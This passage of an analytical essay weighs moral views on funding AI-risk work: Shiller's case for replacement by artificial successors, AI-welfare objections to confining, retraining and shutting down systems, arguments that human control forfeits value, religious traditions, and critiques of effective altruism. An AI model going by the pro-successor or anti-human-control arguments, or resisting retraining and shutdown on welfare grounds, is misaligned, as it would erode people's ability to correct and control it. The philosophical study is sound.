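| AI systems' interests matter | Bad | Depends on how the AI systems and people fare |
| Some AI successors are as valuable as human descendants | Bad for those killed, but the future may keep its value | About as good as a human future |
| Replacement is good if the successor is worthy | Bad, if the view rules out force | Good |
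| Replacement is good regardless | Acceptable | Good |

Only the last position gives a clear reason to object to stopping an AI system from killing everyone. On the others, A could do harm mainly through side effects, such as blocking good successors, as the illustrative table's score of −10 assumes. If a donor thinks these effects are smaller and changes the score to +10, the credence at which B overtakes A rises only from one seventh to one fifth. The change matters much more for the screen, because the pro-successor view no longer rules out A.

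### The argument for a worthy successor

The philosopher Derek Shiller gives the most careful defence of the worthy-successor position in his 2017 article *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*. He starts by assuming that people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to avoid giving these minds human failings such as cruelty, self-defeating desires and physical decline.

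Most people accept that we shouldn't benefit ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations, even if our choice changes who is born. That is why it seems wrong to keep heating the planet for profit, although the people who suffer from it might never have been born otherwise. Shiller argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept the principle his argument needs. We should make future lives much better when we would have to give up relatively little, he says, even if different people are born as a result.

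He gives two reasons for linking the principles. First, if our choices determine who will exist, we can rarely make any particular future person worse off. A duty not to harm the future can then only be a duty not to choose a lower level of well-being over a higher one, which is also a duty to choose the higher one. Second, if only harms counted, we could hardly adopt any major policy, since almost every one does some serious damage in the far future along with its benefits. The second reason also counts against a strict robustness screen.

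On this view, human lives are far from ideal, and the land, energy and effort that sustain them could support artificial beings with much better lives. So once people can make such beings, the "good and decent thing" is to let humanity die out and leave its resources to them.

Shiller limits this conclusion in several ways. He rules out force and suicide, and imagines each generation being smaller than the last. He leaves open whether anyone has an obligation to bring this about, and says people who want children may be entitled to have them. He would also accept keeping small human communities for the sake of diversity.

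He considers three objections. The first is that our imperfections give our lives depth. He replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections make a life better. The second is that we could improve humans instead. He thinks it is easier to build a new kind of being than to repair an old one, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial beings could vary far more than people do.

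All three replies rely on designers having great control over what they make, so Shiller's argument assumes that people have already solved much of the alignment problem. It doesn't support replacement by an AI system that nobody could control. Its supporters therefore have a strong interest in alignment research.

The principle also applies only when the cost to ourselves is low. Shiller thinks the last generations could be comfortable, with one another and their artificial offspring for company. But many people care intensely about whether humanity continues, and they would count its end as an enormous loss even if they were comfortable. Shiller replies that he finds no weighty justification for this preference. The argument depends mainly on whether a preference needs a justification before frustrating it counts as a cost.

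Shiller accepts that his article may be read as a *reductio*, an argument that discredits its premises by showing where they lead. He says a sceptic could deny that people can create artificial minds or know that they have done so, that anything else could replace our value, or that we owe much to future generations. He calls the doubt about artificial minds very reasonable, but notes that it leaves the moral question open, because a better understanding of minds could remove that doubt.

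### Tests for admission

A donor who wants to leave out some views needs a test she is willing to apply to every view. Five tests seem natural, and they give different results for pro-successor, AI-welfare and suffering-focused views.

Requiring coherence excludes very few views. Shiller's position is consistent. The claim that replacement is inevitable isn't a moral view, because it contains no judgment about what is good. Views that base value on a physical quantity are also hard to maintain. If value is complexity, measured by the length of the shortest description of a thing, random noise has the most value. If value is entropy, the best universe is a thin, evenly spread gas. Supporters don't want either result, so they have to change the view into a different one. AI-welfare views are coherent but incomplete, since they need an account of which systems have interests and of how to count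 a system that runs as a thousand copies. The strictest suffering-focused views imply that a paradise isn't worth a pinprick, which is hard to accept but not contradictory.

All three kinds of view have serious defenders. Gloor and Vinding defend suffering-focused ethics, and several philosophers work on the moral status of AI systems. Shiller defended replacement in the academic journal Bioethics, though he didn't insist on his premises. The academic case for replacement is much thinner than the case for the other two, and wealthy supporters don't make up for that. The test also depends on what academics have happened to study, so anyone applying it in 1970 would probably have found no serious defenders of AI welfare.

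Whether a view survives reflection is a better test in principle, but people reflect from different starting points. Shiller asks readers to set aside their attachment to their own species, because similar attachments have led people to favour their own race or sex. His opponents can reflect just as carefully and decide to keep this attachment. Most parents would refuse to have their children replaced by kinder and cleverer ones, and wouldn't consider that a bias. Views about AI welfare may change more as evidence accumulates, because part of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether a system feels anything. Some people still hold suffering-focused views after reflection, and others give them up.

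Bentham's Bulldog proposes improving the reflection by having AI systems study moral questions, because he expects them to become wiser and less selfish than we are. But AI systems can't be neutral judges of whether they should replace humanity or how much their own interests matter. A donor would need a reason to trust them on these questions in particular before relying on their answers.

Requiring compatibility with other people's rights seems the easiest way to exclude pro-successor views, but it may not exclude all of them. Almost everyone wants humans to inherit the future, and nobody has asked them whether they would agree to anything else. A biologist at the New York symposium told Samuel that only a select group of people would make the transition to the next stage of evolution. A plan like that fails the test, and so does racing to build AI at humanity's expense. Shiller's version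 passes, at least on paper, because it uses no force and lets people have children if they want them. However, humanity would then die out only if everyone chose not to have children. If even a few communities refused, humans would share the world with artificial beings, which is much less alarming than extinction.

This test would also exclude views that people want to keep. A suffering-focused view could imply that we should prevent the future by force, which is why Gloor insists that its supporters should not increase the risk of extinction. The total view could imply that we should sacrifice everyone alive today for a slightly better chance of a vast future. AI-welfare views have a similar problem. Bentham's Bulldog expects that digital minds with political rights would eventually be numerous enough to outvote humans on nearly every decision, so humans would lose control of their own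 affairs. Applied strictly, the test would exclude the total view, which supplies the best-known case for A. It works better as a limit on what a donor does than as a test of which views she consults. She can refuse to fund anything that violates people's rights and still consider how the remaining options rank under each view.

Applying the test of freedom from self-interest means looking at why people hold a view. People who build advanced AI have often heard that it could kill everyone, and most of them also want to think of themselves as good. Believing that their work will produce humanity's rightful heir removes this tension and lets them see themselves as heroes. The belief also comforts anyone who expects to become obsolete. An idea that meets such strong needs can spread quickly whether or not it is true. AI systems may also help spread it, since a chatbot that persuades people it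 is conscious may win more of their time and loyalty.

This is a good reason not to treat the idea's popularity in Silicon Valley as evidence for it. It doesn't refute Shiller's argument, which has to be answered on its merits. The same kind of explanation also applies to the idea's opponents. The present-people view is convenient for present people, and the wish for humanity to continue is, as Shiller says, what one would expect from creatures attached to their own existence. AI companies have mixed motives about AI welfare, because a product that seems to be a person may attract customers, but one with rights would be expensive to run. Suffering-focused views are the least open to this kind of explanation, because they offer their supporters neither wealth nor a glorious future and are often depressing to believe.

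No single test excludes pro-successor views while keeping both the total view and the present-people view. A donor who applied the same tests to every view would probably drop the unconditional claim that replacement is good, keep Shiller's conditional version with a low credence, and keep the other two views.

### Partiality to humans

The most persuasive objection to pro-successor views is that people are entitled to prefer their own kind. A person who loves her family doesn't have to show that it is the best family. In the same way, she can want human beings to continue without claiming that they are better than whatever might replace them. She may accept that her descendants will differ from her as much as we differ from our distant ancestors, provided that each generation grows out of the last and approves of the change, but she refuses to have another line of beings put in their place.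 Samuel similarly argues that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us".

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, argued in a lecture at Harvard that humanity's record of building societies justifies its continued control of events, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. He said AI systems might join the conversation, but it would remain a human one. He calls this partiality toward humans "human chauvinism". The newspaper's reviewer agreed that humans should stay in charge but thought Ball had not shown why, because his account gave no role to virtue or value.

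Partiality to one's own family has limits that most people recognise. A mother may spend her money on her own child instead of a stranger's, but she may not harm the stranger's child to give hers an advantage. If partiality to humans works the same way, it entitles people to refuse to be replaced, but not to ignore the suffering of AI systems. It therefore counts against the worthy-successor position but not against AI-welfare views.

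Partiality to humans is also a moral view, and a donor who finds it convincing should add it to her list. Suppose its scores match those of the present-people view, although it also gives weight to unborn grandchildren. If she gives all five views equal credence, the averages are 54 for A and 44 for B, so A regains the lead it lost when she added the pro-successor view. Under a screen, the addition doesn't help A, because no view can cancel another's veto. A donor who finds the pro-successor view repellent can then protect A only by removing that view.

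### The danger of circularity

If pro-successor views are excluded because they object to preventing extinction, the claim that preventing extinction is good on every plausible view becomes empty. Any intervention would pass the screen if its supporters could dismiss a view as implausible for opposing it. Supporters of D, for example, could exclude the present-people view on the ground that no decent view is indifferent to the suffering of AI systems.

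Defenders of the shortcut can reply that people always judge moral theories partly by their implications. If a theory recommended torturing children for fun, nobody would wait to find a flaw in its premises before rejecting it. This is a fair reply, and it would justify a very low credence in the claim that any successor to humanity would be acceptable. But it relies on a judgment that human extinction would be terrible, and a donor who makes that judgment can defend it directly, without using a screen to establish that preventing extinction is good.

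She can reduce the circularity by choosing her tests before she looks at the scores and by using the same tests on views she likes. She can also report her result more exactly, as "good on every view that values the continuation of humanity" rather than "good on every plausible view". The first claim is narrower, but it is true of A in more cases, and other people can see which views it leaves out.

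Changing the intervention can sometimes remove the need to exclude anyone's views. Someone who holds Shiller's view would accept work that prevents AI systems from seizing power or killing people and leaves later generations free to decide what kinds of beings should inherit the world. He wants people to accept their replacement and their successors to have good lives, and an uncontrolled AI system would probably achieve neither. In the illustrative table, this version of A would still face the suffering-focused objection but not the pro-successor one.

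### AI-welfare views

AI-welfare views should be discussed separately from pro-successor views because they don't imply that anyone should be replaced. They concern how people should treat the AI systems they build, including how they try to make those systems safe.

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims have argued that AI safety and AI welfare are in some tension, because safety researchers use methods that would be troubling if used on humans or animals. Researchers confine systems, monitor them constantly, and deceive them in tests to see how they behave when they seem to be unobserved. Companies retrain systems to change their goals, and shut them down when they are no longer useful. If these systems have interests, some of these methods may be serious wrongs, and companies apply them to a very large number of systems.

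It isn't easy to tell which methods would harm AI systems. Shutting down a system may be harmless if it has no wish to continue, or if someone can restart it unchanged. Retraining might help a system that was distressed by its own goals, or it might amount to replacing one individual with another. Asking the systems doesn't settle the question, because companies train them in how to talk about themselves. Shiller suggests that, as with animals, we should think an artificial mind has experiences similar to ours if it behaves as we do as a result of similar processes. But it is hard to know whether the processes are similar, since a system trained on human writing may produce human-sounding reports by quite different means.

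Safety and welfare also support each other in some ways. Researchers who can tell what a system wants can more easily control it and avoid harming it. A system with fewer goals that it will have to abandon has less reason to resist and less to be frustrated about. Developing AI more slowly would give people time to study both safety and welfare. A catastrophe in which rival AI systems fought one another might be bad for many of those systems, which gives people who care about AI welfare another reason to support B.

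The illustrative table has no row for AI-welfare views, but a rough calculation shows how much they would change. Suppose that, counting only the interests of AI systems, A scores −30 because of confinement and retraining, and D scores 100. These numbers are invented too. Now take a view that gives a weight *w* to AI systems' interests and the rest to people alive today, whose scores are 100 for A and −5 for D:

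A: 100(1 − *w*) − 30*w* = 100 − 130*w*

D: −5(1 − *w*) + 100*w* = −5 + 105*w*

A's score stays positive unless AI systems get more than about 77% of the weight, and D's becomes positive once they get about 5%. Giving AI systems some moral weight is therefore unlikely to block work on preventing extinction, and a small amount is enough to answer the objection that protecting them wastes people's money. A donor who keeps the pure present-people view on her list would still have to reject D as a separate project, because D scores −5 on that view.

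The disagreement is sharper over who should be in control in the long run. Bentham's Bulldog predicts that if humans stay in charge, the future will follow no particular moral theory. He guesses that such a future would achieve less than a tenth of the value of one guided by a compromise among reasonable theories, which would in turn achieve less than a tenth of the value of one that followed the correct theory, if there is one. Together, these guesses imply that continued human control would lose more than 99% of the possible value. He therefore says that his arguments give some reason to be wary of many attempts to prevent people from gradually losing power to AI. A donor might well fund such attempts as part of A.

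He doesn't want people to hand over power soon. He first wants strong evidence that the systems have no hidden plans, have stable preferences, are willing to revise their values, and have made good decisions where less was at stake. Researchers would have to gather much of that evidence by testing and monitoring the systems, which raises concerns about the systems' welfare. On his view, some harm to AI systems now may be necessary before people can trust them with rights later. A view that gives AI systems the same protection as human research subjects, who can refuse to take part, would forbid some of those tests. Two supporters of AI welfare could therefore disagree about whether the same safety project is good or bad, and a donor who lists both versions of the view would have to drop the project or change how researchers carry it out.

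## Religious and non-Western moral traditions

The views in the illustrative table come mostly from modern academic philosophy, but most people learn what is good from other sources, often a religion. A donor who wants every plausible view to approve of her projects therefore has to ask what religious and other moral traditions imply about AI. These traditions have serious defenders and have survived centuries of reflection, so a donor who counts Shiller's view about artificial successors as plausible can hardly leave them out.

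### Catholic teaching

Catholicism has a central authority that issues official teaching, so its position is easier to state than most. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on AI that Pope Francis approved, discusses human extinction as part of the problem of autonomous weapons. It argues that machines that can kill precisely on their own are a small step from machines capable of large-scale destruction, and that this danger "demands serious attention". It treats misuse by malicious people as a more immediate concern.

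*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) describes humanity as choosing between a new Tower of Babel and a city where God and people live together. It is an encyclical, which carries more authority than a note from Vatican offices. On the day it was released, Cardinal Fernandez (2026) drew attention to Leo's statement that humanity "must not be replaced or surpassed". That standard would rule out even Shiller's version of replacement, in which nobody uses force.

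Shiller argues partly from human failings, which he thinks designers could leave out of artificial minds. Leo, by contrast, wrote that people often flourish through their limitations and not merely despite them, according to CommBox's summary, *Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*. *Leo's First Encyclical*, from Where Peter Is, quotes his description of dignity as a gift from God that doesn't depend on a person's capacities. On this view, an AI system would not gain dignity even by outperforming people at everything.

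A Catholic donor would therefore support A (preventing extinction). She could also support slowing AI development in some cases. According to OSV News' *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo wrote that people who ask for "a slower pace in adopting AI" are not opposing progress, and he called for political action capable of slowing things down, though he did not reject the technology. The donor has no direct reason to support D (protections for AI systems), since the Vatican holds that even a system that seemed truly intelligent would only perform functions, and that nobody should give AI "undue worth". She might still support rules against cruelty to lifelike machines if such cruelty made people crueller to one another. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, gave a similar reason against cruelty to animals.

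Catholics can disagree about how far into the future their responsibility reaches. Leo quoted a passage from Tolkien in which a wizard says that our part is not to master "all the tides of the world" but to do what we can in our own time, so that later generations have "clean earth to till". A donor could take this as a reason to prevent an AI catastrophe now or to distrust plans for the next billion years. *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk* expresses hope that the Church will do more to protect humanity's survival, because Christian faith can help people feel connected to distant descendants. Critics doubt that Christians can adopt this concern unchanged, because they think the idea that humanity might end by accident, for no purpose, became possible only when people stopped believing that God directs history.

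### Aquinas and human extinction

In *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, the philosopher Stefan Riedener (2021) works out what Aquinas's ethics would imply about extinction. He grants that the utilitarian case is simpler. If humanity lasted another billion years, with ten billion people alive at a time and each living for 100 years, 100 million billion people would be yet to live. Making that future more likely by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a billion lives. Riedener thinks Christians should care about extinction almost as much as utilitarians do, though his argument doesn't depend on the number of lives.

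He begins with natural law. Aquinas held that human beings' natural inclinations reveal God's plan for them, and that one of these inclinations is to have and raise children. Individuals may stay celibate, because the duty to procreate falls on humanity as a whole. If humanity destroyed itself, it would fail in that duty completely and permanently.

Human extinction through a technology people couldn't control would involve pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest sin. Pride means reaching for powers that belong to God, such as deciding who lives and who dies. People who went extinct this way would have overrated their own mastery and made such a decision for everyone who might have lived.

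Finally, Riedener considers what the universe would lose without humans. Aquinas holds that humans are the only physical creatures made in God's image, so for him a world of flourishing societies differs in kind from a world containing one lizard enjoying the sun, and not only in degree, as it does for a standard utilitarian.

A believer might reply that a loving God would not let humanity die out. Riedener answers that Christians who trust God still stop at red lights and check their brakes, and that the Bible contains more scenes of a grim end than promises of a boundless earthly future. Dominic Roser, whose work Riedener discusses, suggests that Christians may give up some control. Riedener finds that position unstable because he thinks God's existence would justify either full caution or none.

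AI developers could say that they don't intend to kill anyone. Aquinas allowed some acts that cause foreseen harm if the person intends something good, the harm is proportionate to that good, and the act is necessary. Philosophers call this the doctrine of double effect. Riedener answers that a driver who speeds over a crossing to get to a meeting on time can't use this excuse. He thinks safety measures would reduce AI's promised benefits only a little, so the risk isn't necessary. Someone who expects delay to lead to many deaths would reject that factual claim.

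Riedener concludes that avoiding extinction is a strict duty not to do something terrible, like the duty not to kill, rather than a kind of charity. On this view, generosity elsewhere can't make up for neglecting the duty, and the duty doesn't weaken when the victims live far in the future.

This conclusion fits an AI company better than it fits a donor. Riedener mainly asks what humanity as a whole ought to do and sets aside what each person ought to do. A donor who doesn't build AI isn't taking the reckless risk herself. Her grant to a safety group protects other people from a risk somebody else is creating, which looks much more like charity, and Aquinas thought people should favour those closest to them in charity.

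Riedener's main argument also covers only extinction in which no other intelligence takes over from humans. It therefore excludes Gloor's worst case, in which an AI system kills everyone and then spreads through space, although that outcome would seem just as wrong on grounds of natural law and humility. Riedener raises but doesn't answer the questions of whether people who turned themselves into an AI would miss their purpose or fulfil it, and whether a more perfect form of reason would make the universe more valuable.

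### Islamic writing on AI

Muslim scholars reach their rulings by interpreting scripture and earlier law, and Islam has no equivalent of the pope. Many jurists hold that the law exists to protect religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. Human extinction would destroy all five, so there is a straightforward Islamic case for preventing it. Noordin and Zailan (2025) connect warnings about AI from Geoffrey Hinton and others with Islamic teaching on accountability.

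Muslims disagree more about the pace of development. The Yaqeen Institute's *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (fiqh is Islamic jurisprudence) argues that people should judge the purposes and design of AI systems from the outset, before harms take root. The National's *The Muslim world should develop halal AI ecosystems* (2025) proposes a council of scholars, technologists and ethicists whose guidance would speed up innovation responsibly. Part of the reason for wanting faster development is that existing systems often serve Muslims badly. Facial recognition is likely to misidentify women who wear headscarves, and banks that avoid interest can't easily use credit models trained on interest-based lending. People who want these problems fixed may see a general slowdown as a delay.

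In *The Future and the Artificial*, Yaqub Chaudhary (2024) wants individuals and communities to remain able to refuse AI in their institutions, products and services. This could count against some ways of preventing extinction, such as a worldwide AI monitoring system that nobody could opt out of. Such a system might stop every dangerous project but also leave people unable to refuse AI.

The Islamic idea most relevant to protecting AI systems may be ghayb, the unseen. In *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (2026), researchers compare it with the problem of explaining consciousness, which they think neuroscience can't solve. If they are right, no test may ever show whether an AI system feels anything. One jurist might take that as a reason to treat such systems carefully. Another might say that caution in a hospital protects a patient everyone already recognises as a person, and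 that nobody has reason to recognise a machine as one.

### Buddhist, Confucian and Ubuntu ideas

Few Buddhists would welcome extinction as a way to end suffering, even though Buddhist ethics resembles a suffering-focused view in seeking that end. The first Buddhist precept forbids killing. According to the traditional doctrine of rebirth, beings who die are born again, so killing everyone would not release them from suffering. Buddhists also traditionally regard a human life as a rare chance to reach awakening. A Buddhist could therefore give A a positive score, whereas the suffering-focused row of the table has −20. Buddhists who don't take rebirth literally can't rely on the argument from rebirth, but they can still appeal to the precept. Buddhist compassion extends to every being that can suffer, so Buddhists' support for D would depend mostly on whether AI systems can suffer.

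Confucian ethics starts from roles, such as those of parent and child. Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BC, thought the worst way to fail one's parents was to leave no descendants, and human extinction would mean that every family had failed in this way. A Confucian might also want AI to develop more slowly if it changed family life faster than people could adapt. Whether an AI system deserves protection might depend on its place in a household or community, so the answer could differ for a companion robot and a program that sorts invoices.

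In Ubuntu, an ethical tradition of southern Africa, a person becomes a person through other people. Many accounts include ancestors and people not yet born in the community, which gives its living members a reason to keep it going. Followers can disagree about whether a machine could ever belong to it.

These are applications of general teachings, and believers could dispute each of them. *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) questions the subject itself, associating the fear of AI as a rival species particularly with Western thought. It argues that people in many other traditions understand the arrival of powerful non-human beings as a shift in the moral or cosmic balance. These differences could change what people do about AI and which harms they notice first. They are little evidence of how likely extinction is, since a dangerous system could kill people whatever they believe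 about it.

### What a score leaves out

The parliament software from Rethink Priorities describes moral views by what they value and how much risk they accept, but not by the means they forbid. Its designers represented Kantian duties against harm by giving more weight to preventing bad outcomes and making the view very averse to risk. But a duty not to kill is different from the goal of reducing the number of killings, because that goal alone could justify killing one person to save five, which a Kantian would normally forbid.

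The designers acknowledge that their tool may not suit some views, because people who judge acts by duty might care more about what is permissible than about value, and might behave differently in a parliament.

Suppose an organisation proposes a defence system that would destroy any data centre running a dangerous AI, and kill the staff inside, without human approval. The Vatican's 2025 note repeats Pope Francis's demand that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being", so Catholic teaching forbids such a system.

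A donor could add a Catholic row to her table by giving F 100 points for preventing extinction, the same as A, and subtracting 400 if it kills anyone. These numbers are invented, like the rest of the table. If F is certain to strike, it scores −300 and fails the screen, as it should. If there is only a 20% chance of a strike, it scores 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 20 and passes. The version that is certain to strike also passes if she gives it a fifth of her money and A the rest, since 0.2 × (−300) + 0.8 × 100 = 20. A Catholic who accepts the prohibition would refuse both plans, because both give a machine the power to decide who dies.

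A bigger penalty doesn't solve the problem. If each use of F carried a 40,000-point penalty, F would still pass whenever the chance of a strike was below 0.25%. An infinite penalty would block F at any probability, but it would also block C (incident reporting), since a published report might conceivably help someone design such a weapon. Under averaging, an infinite penalty would also produce fanaticism.

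The donor would represent the prohibition better by removing F from her options before she scores anything. She would still have some weighing to do, since Riedener thinks people today should use expected value, or something like it, when they apply double effect to uncertain harms. Intentions matter too, so two projects with the same results could get different verdicts. Standards of evidence can raise the same difficulty. *AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* calls for a legal doctrine on when a machine's probability counts as sufficient proof. A donor would multiply a 30% chance by the size of the benefit, but a jurist might first ask whether 30% is enough to act on.

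Beliefs about the end of the world are just as hard to score. Many Christians and Muslims expect God to end the present world and believe this will complete his plan, but they can also believe it would be a terrible sin for people to end it themselves. A table that scores only outcomes would give both endings the same score if they left the Earth in the same condition.

Trust in God can also give people a reason to act that doesn't depend on the size of the result. According to a saying attributed to Muhammad, someone who is holding a sapling when the Last Hour arrives should plant it. A believer with this attitude could work hard to prevent extinction without thinking that the future depends on her, and she would not consider the work more urgent if astronomers found more habitable planets. Her view would give A a positive score, but a donor who chose 100 or 1,000 to represent it would be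 making up the number.

Duties that come with relationships belong to particular people. A Confucian son can't fulfill his duty to his own mother by paying for a machine that visits a thousand other mothers, even though the machine might provide far more companionship. A donor who records how much companionship each project produces would also need to record who owes it to whom.

### Whether more traditions mean more agreement

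Adding these traditions gives A more supporters, and most of their reasons don't depend on the total view. That would help A in a vote or a bargain, but it makes no difference under a robustness screen because A already fails on two rows of the table. B (preventing large-scale cruelty and conflict) would probably still pass because all these traditions condemn cruelty. C probably would too, since Leo calls for independent audits and transparent algorithms. But each tradition also brings prohibitions, which would rule out more ways of carrying out even B. D could gain another opponent if its supporters described AI systems as persons.

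The result also depends on who speaks for each tradition. Riedener insists that there is no single Christian moral doctrine. Paul seems to have thought it would be best if everyone were celibate, and the Cathars, a medieval movement, considered reproduction evil. The clergyman William Paley defended a Christian form of utilitarianism. A row labelled "Christianity" could therefore record agreement with the total view or opposition to bringing anyone into existence, depending on whose view it represents. Claims that a tradition is unanimous are suspect for the same reason. Engels says in *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Transhumanism in Islamic Thought* that Muslim authorities unanimously condemn humanlike robots because of the ban on making images of people, but Islam has no body that could make such a judgment binding on all of them.

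People from different traditions have begun to discuss these questions together. *Human Extinction from a Thomist Perspective* (2021), the published version of Riedener's paper, appeared in a book of essays on effective altruism and religion. Leo presented his encyclical alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. In 2024, leaders of several religions, including Buddhism, met in Hiroshima to endorse the Rome Call for AI Ethics. A Vatican academy had launched the Call four years earlier as a set of principles such as transparency and privacy.

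Agreement on principles this general is weak evidence of agreement on projects. A better test would ask scholars from each tradition to judge the same detailed proposals, including ones like F, one at a time before they met. The organisers could then see which objections disappeared when the means changed and which were to the goal itself.

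## The charge that the list of views reflects one community

Much of the published work on whether AI projects are morally robust comes from people in or near effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible. Critics suspect that the habits of this community settle the answer before anyone scores a project. Their suspicion amounts to an argument:

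1. The people who test interventions for robustness choose the moral views.
2. These people share a narrow background.
3. The views they choose differ mainly on questions that divide their own circle.
4. Therefore an intervention that is "good on every plausible view" may only be good on several versions of one outlook.

The testers clearly choose the views. Rethink Priorities filled its parliament tool with "positions about which many in the EA [effective altruism] community might be uncertain". Users can edit these views, but the default list reflects that community's own doubts. Someone always has to choose, however, so this premise matters only if the other two are true.

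### The people who choose

In the 2019 survey of effective altruists, about 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarian consequentialism and 12% with other kinds of consequentialism. About 8% chose virtue ethics, 3.5% deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules), and 9.5% something else. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, less than a third of the combined share among effective altruists.

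The respondents chose from a short list of undefined terms. They also named the view they identified with most, which doesn't show how they divided their credence among the views. Someone who picked utilitarianism may still take rights seriously.

Rethink Charity reported that 71% of the survey's respondents were male, 87% were white, 72% were on the left or centre-left, and 86% were agnostic, atheist or non-religious. People like this are unlikely to think first of Catholic or Islamic objections when they list plausible moral views.

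People who work on AI safety are even less varied in some respects. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported on about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists who didn't do technical alignment work. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one among the researchers and two to one among the others. Only four of the researchers and two of the effective altruists called themselves conservative. Both groups scored low on traditionalism, a scale that covers respect for authority, loyalty and social norms. AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on two online forums, so it may have missed researchers who don't read them.

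Some of these differences predict what people think about AI. In the same survey, a researcher's score for valuing personal liberty was the best predictor of whether they supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Women were slightly less likely than men to think of alignment as controlling AI systems rather than coexisting with them, but with nine men to every woman, the comparison includes only about a dozen women.

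AI researchers in general come from a wider range of places. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of about 540 of them, 49% came originally from Asia and 33% from Europe. Region of origin and race are different measures, but the contrast with a community that is 87% white is striking. The field isn't representative either. Only four of those surveyed came from Africa, and about two thirds were 35 or younger.

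### Disagreements inside the circle

People with similar backgrounds can still disagree. A quarter of the utilitarians in the 2019 survey, or about 17% of all respondents, leaned towards negative utilitarianism, the view that preventing suffering matters but creating happiness doesn't. Members of the community therefore disagree over the total and suffering-focused views, and that disagreement is why A (preventing extinction) fails in the illustrative table.

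Members also disagree about causes. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that in the 2024 survey, more than a third put climate change near the top, while a similar share thought it should get little or no funding. The effective altruists AE Studio surveyed rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, although they expected the community to prefer AI risk. Only about a quarter agreed that the movement should focus mainly on longtermist causes, which aim to improve the far future.

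That last result probably understates support for AI work, because AE Studio left technical alignment researchers out of this sample. In an earlier survey of the movement, Moss and Schmiess found that support for longtermist causes rises with engagement. The staff who compile lists of moral views are presumably among the most engaged. AE Studio noticed that the distribution of funding is closer to what members think the community believes than to what they believe themselves.

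So the third premise can't mean that the community's views are all alike. It is stronger as a claim about which questions they disagree on. The four views in the illustrative table disagree about whose well-being counts, how much suffering matters, and whether AI successors could replace us. None is mainly about who has the right to decide or who bears the burden of other people's safety.

Suppose a donor adds a fifth view, again with invented scores, that prioritizes justice between powerful and powerless people. On this view, C (incident reporting) scores 100, because published reports help people harmed by AI to hold companies accountable, and B (preventing large-scale cruelty and conflict) scores 60. A scores −15, because much of the money would strengthen the companies already in charge. D (protections for AI systems) scores −10, because it could distract attention from the people who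 work for those companies.

B and C still pass the screen. A mix of one tenth A and nine tenths B beat C on all four original views, but on the justice view the mix scores 52.5 and C scores 100. C looked pointless only because the original views gave little weight to what it does.

Adding a view can't cancel another view's veto, so the charge casts doubt only on claims that an intervention passes. It gives no reason to doubt that A fails, unless critics also want to remove a view.

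The two views in the table that reject A could be much rarer outside the community than inside it, and the religious traditions in the previous section mostly condemn extinction. A list drawn from one community can therefore make preventing extinction look more controversial than it is.

### The published criticisms

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make the most sweeping version of the charge. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue in a 2024 paper that the values behind much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could do almost any intellectual task, have their roots in Anglo-American eugenics. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru runs, introduces the paper on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

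If these movements form one family, agreement between them is weak evidence of robustness. The total view and the pro-successor view might both favour a project for the same inherited reason, much as two newspapers can repeat the same mistaken report.

But the idea of a single bundle doesn't predict people's positions on AI very well. Many alignment researchers belong to movements on the list, yet more than 60% of those in AE Studio's survey supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Gebru and Torres could reasonably answer that they are describing the ideas that drive AI companies, not every member of every movement, but that would make their paper less useful as evidence about who draws up lists of moral views.

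Cremer and Kemp's criticism, first published in 2021, bears more directly on robustness. They call the dominant way of studying existential risk the techno-utopian approach. It combines the total view with longtermism and transhumanism, the belief that exploring enhanced or posthuman ways of living is valuable. Under one of its founding definitions, a permanent failure to reach technological maturity counts as an existential catastrophe. A billion years of peaceful, fair and sustainable human life with little new technology would then be in the same category as extinction by nuclear war.

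Later definitions avoid this by referring to the loss of humanity's "potential" without defining the term. Cremer and Kemp think this vagueness can make matters worse, because a reader can challenge an open commitment to transhumanism but may not notice a hidden one.

Cremer and Kemp say that most people don't share the techno-utopian approach, which is very plausible, but their direct evidence is thin. A 2007 survey of a transhumanist association found that 90% of its 760 respondents were male, which is weak evidence about AI safety researchers today. Studies have found that public support for the view that adding happy people to the world is good depends on the context and the wording. Cremer and Kemp ask for more such research.

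Other critics object to what the community pays attention to. Decolonial writers on AI ethics compare the AI industry with older arrangements in which rich countries profited from the labour and resources of poor ones. TIME reported that Gebru's institute studies the industry's dependence on badly paid and insecure workers, many in the Global South. Quinn (2026) praises the book *Disabling Intelligences* for cutting through both AI hype and "doomerism" by describing AI systems as engines of discrimination.

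Part of this disagreement is about facts. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction will give A a low score on the total view, the present-people view and most others. Adding a row for "critics of AI doomerism" would treat their forecast as a moral view. The donor should add the concern about exploited workers to her list of views and consider the doubt about extinction when estimating what A would achieve.

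### Replies to the charge

Defenders can say that an argument's origin doesn't refute it. Several founders of modern statistics were eugenicists, but that is no reason to reject the correlation coefficient. Cremer and Kemp agree that a field's representativeness "says nothing about whether its philosophical pillars are wrong or right".

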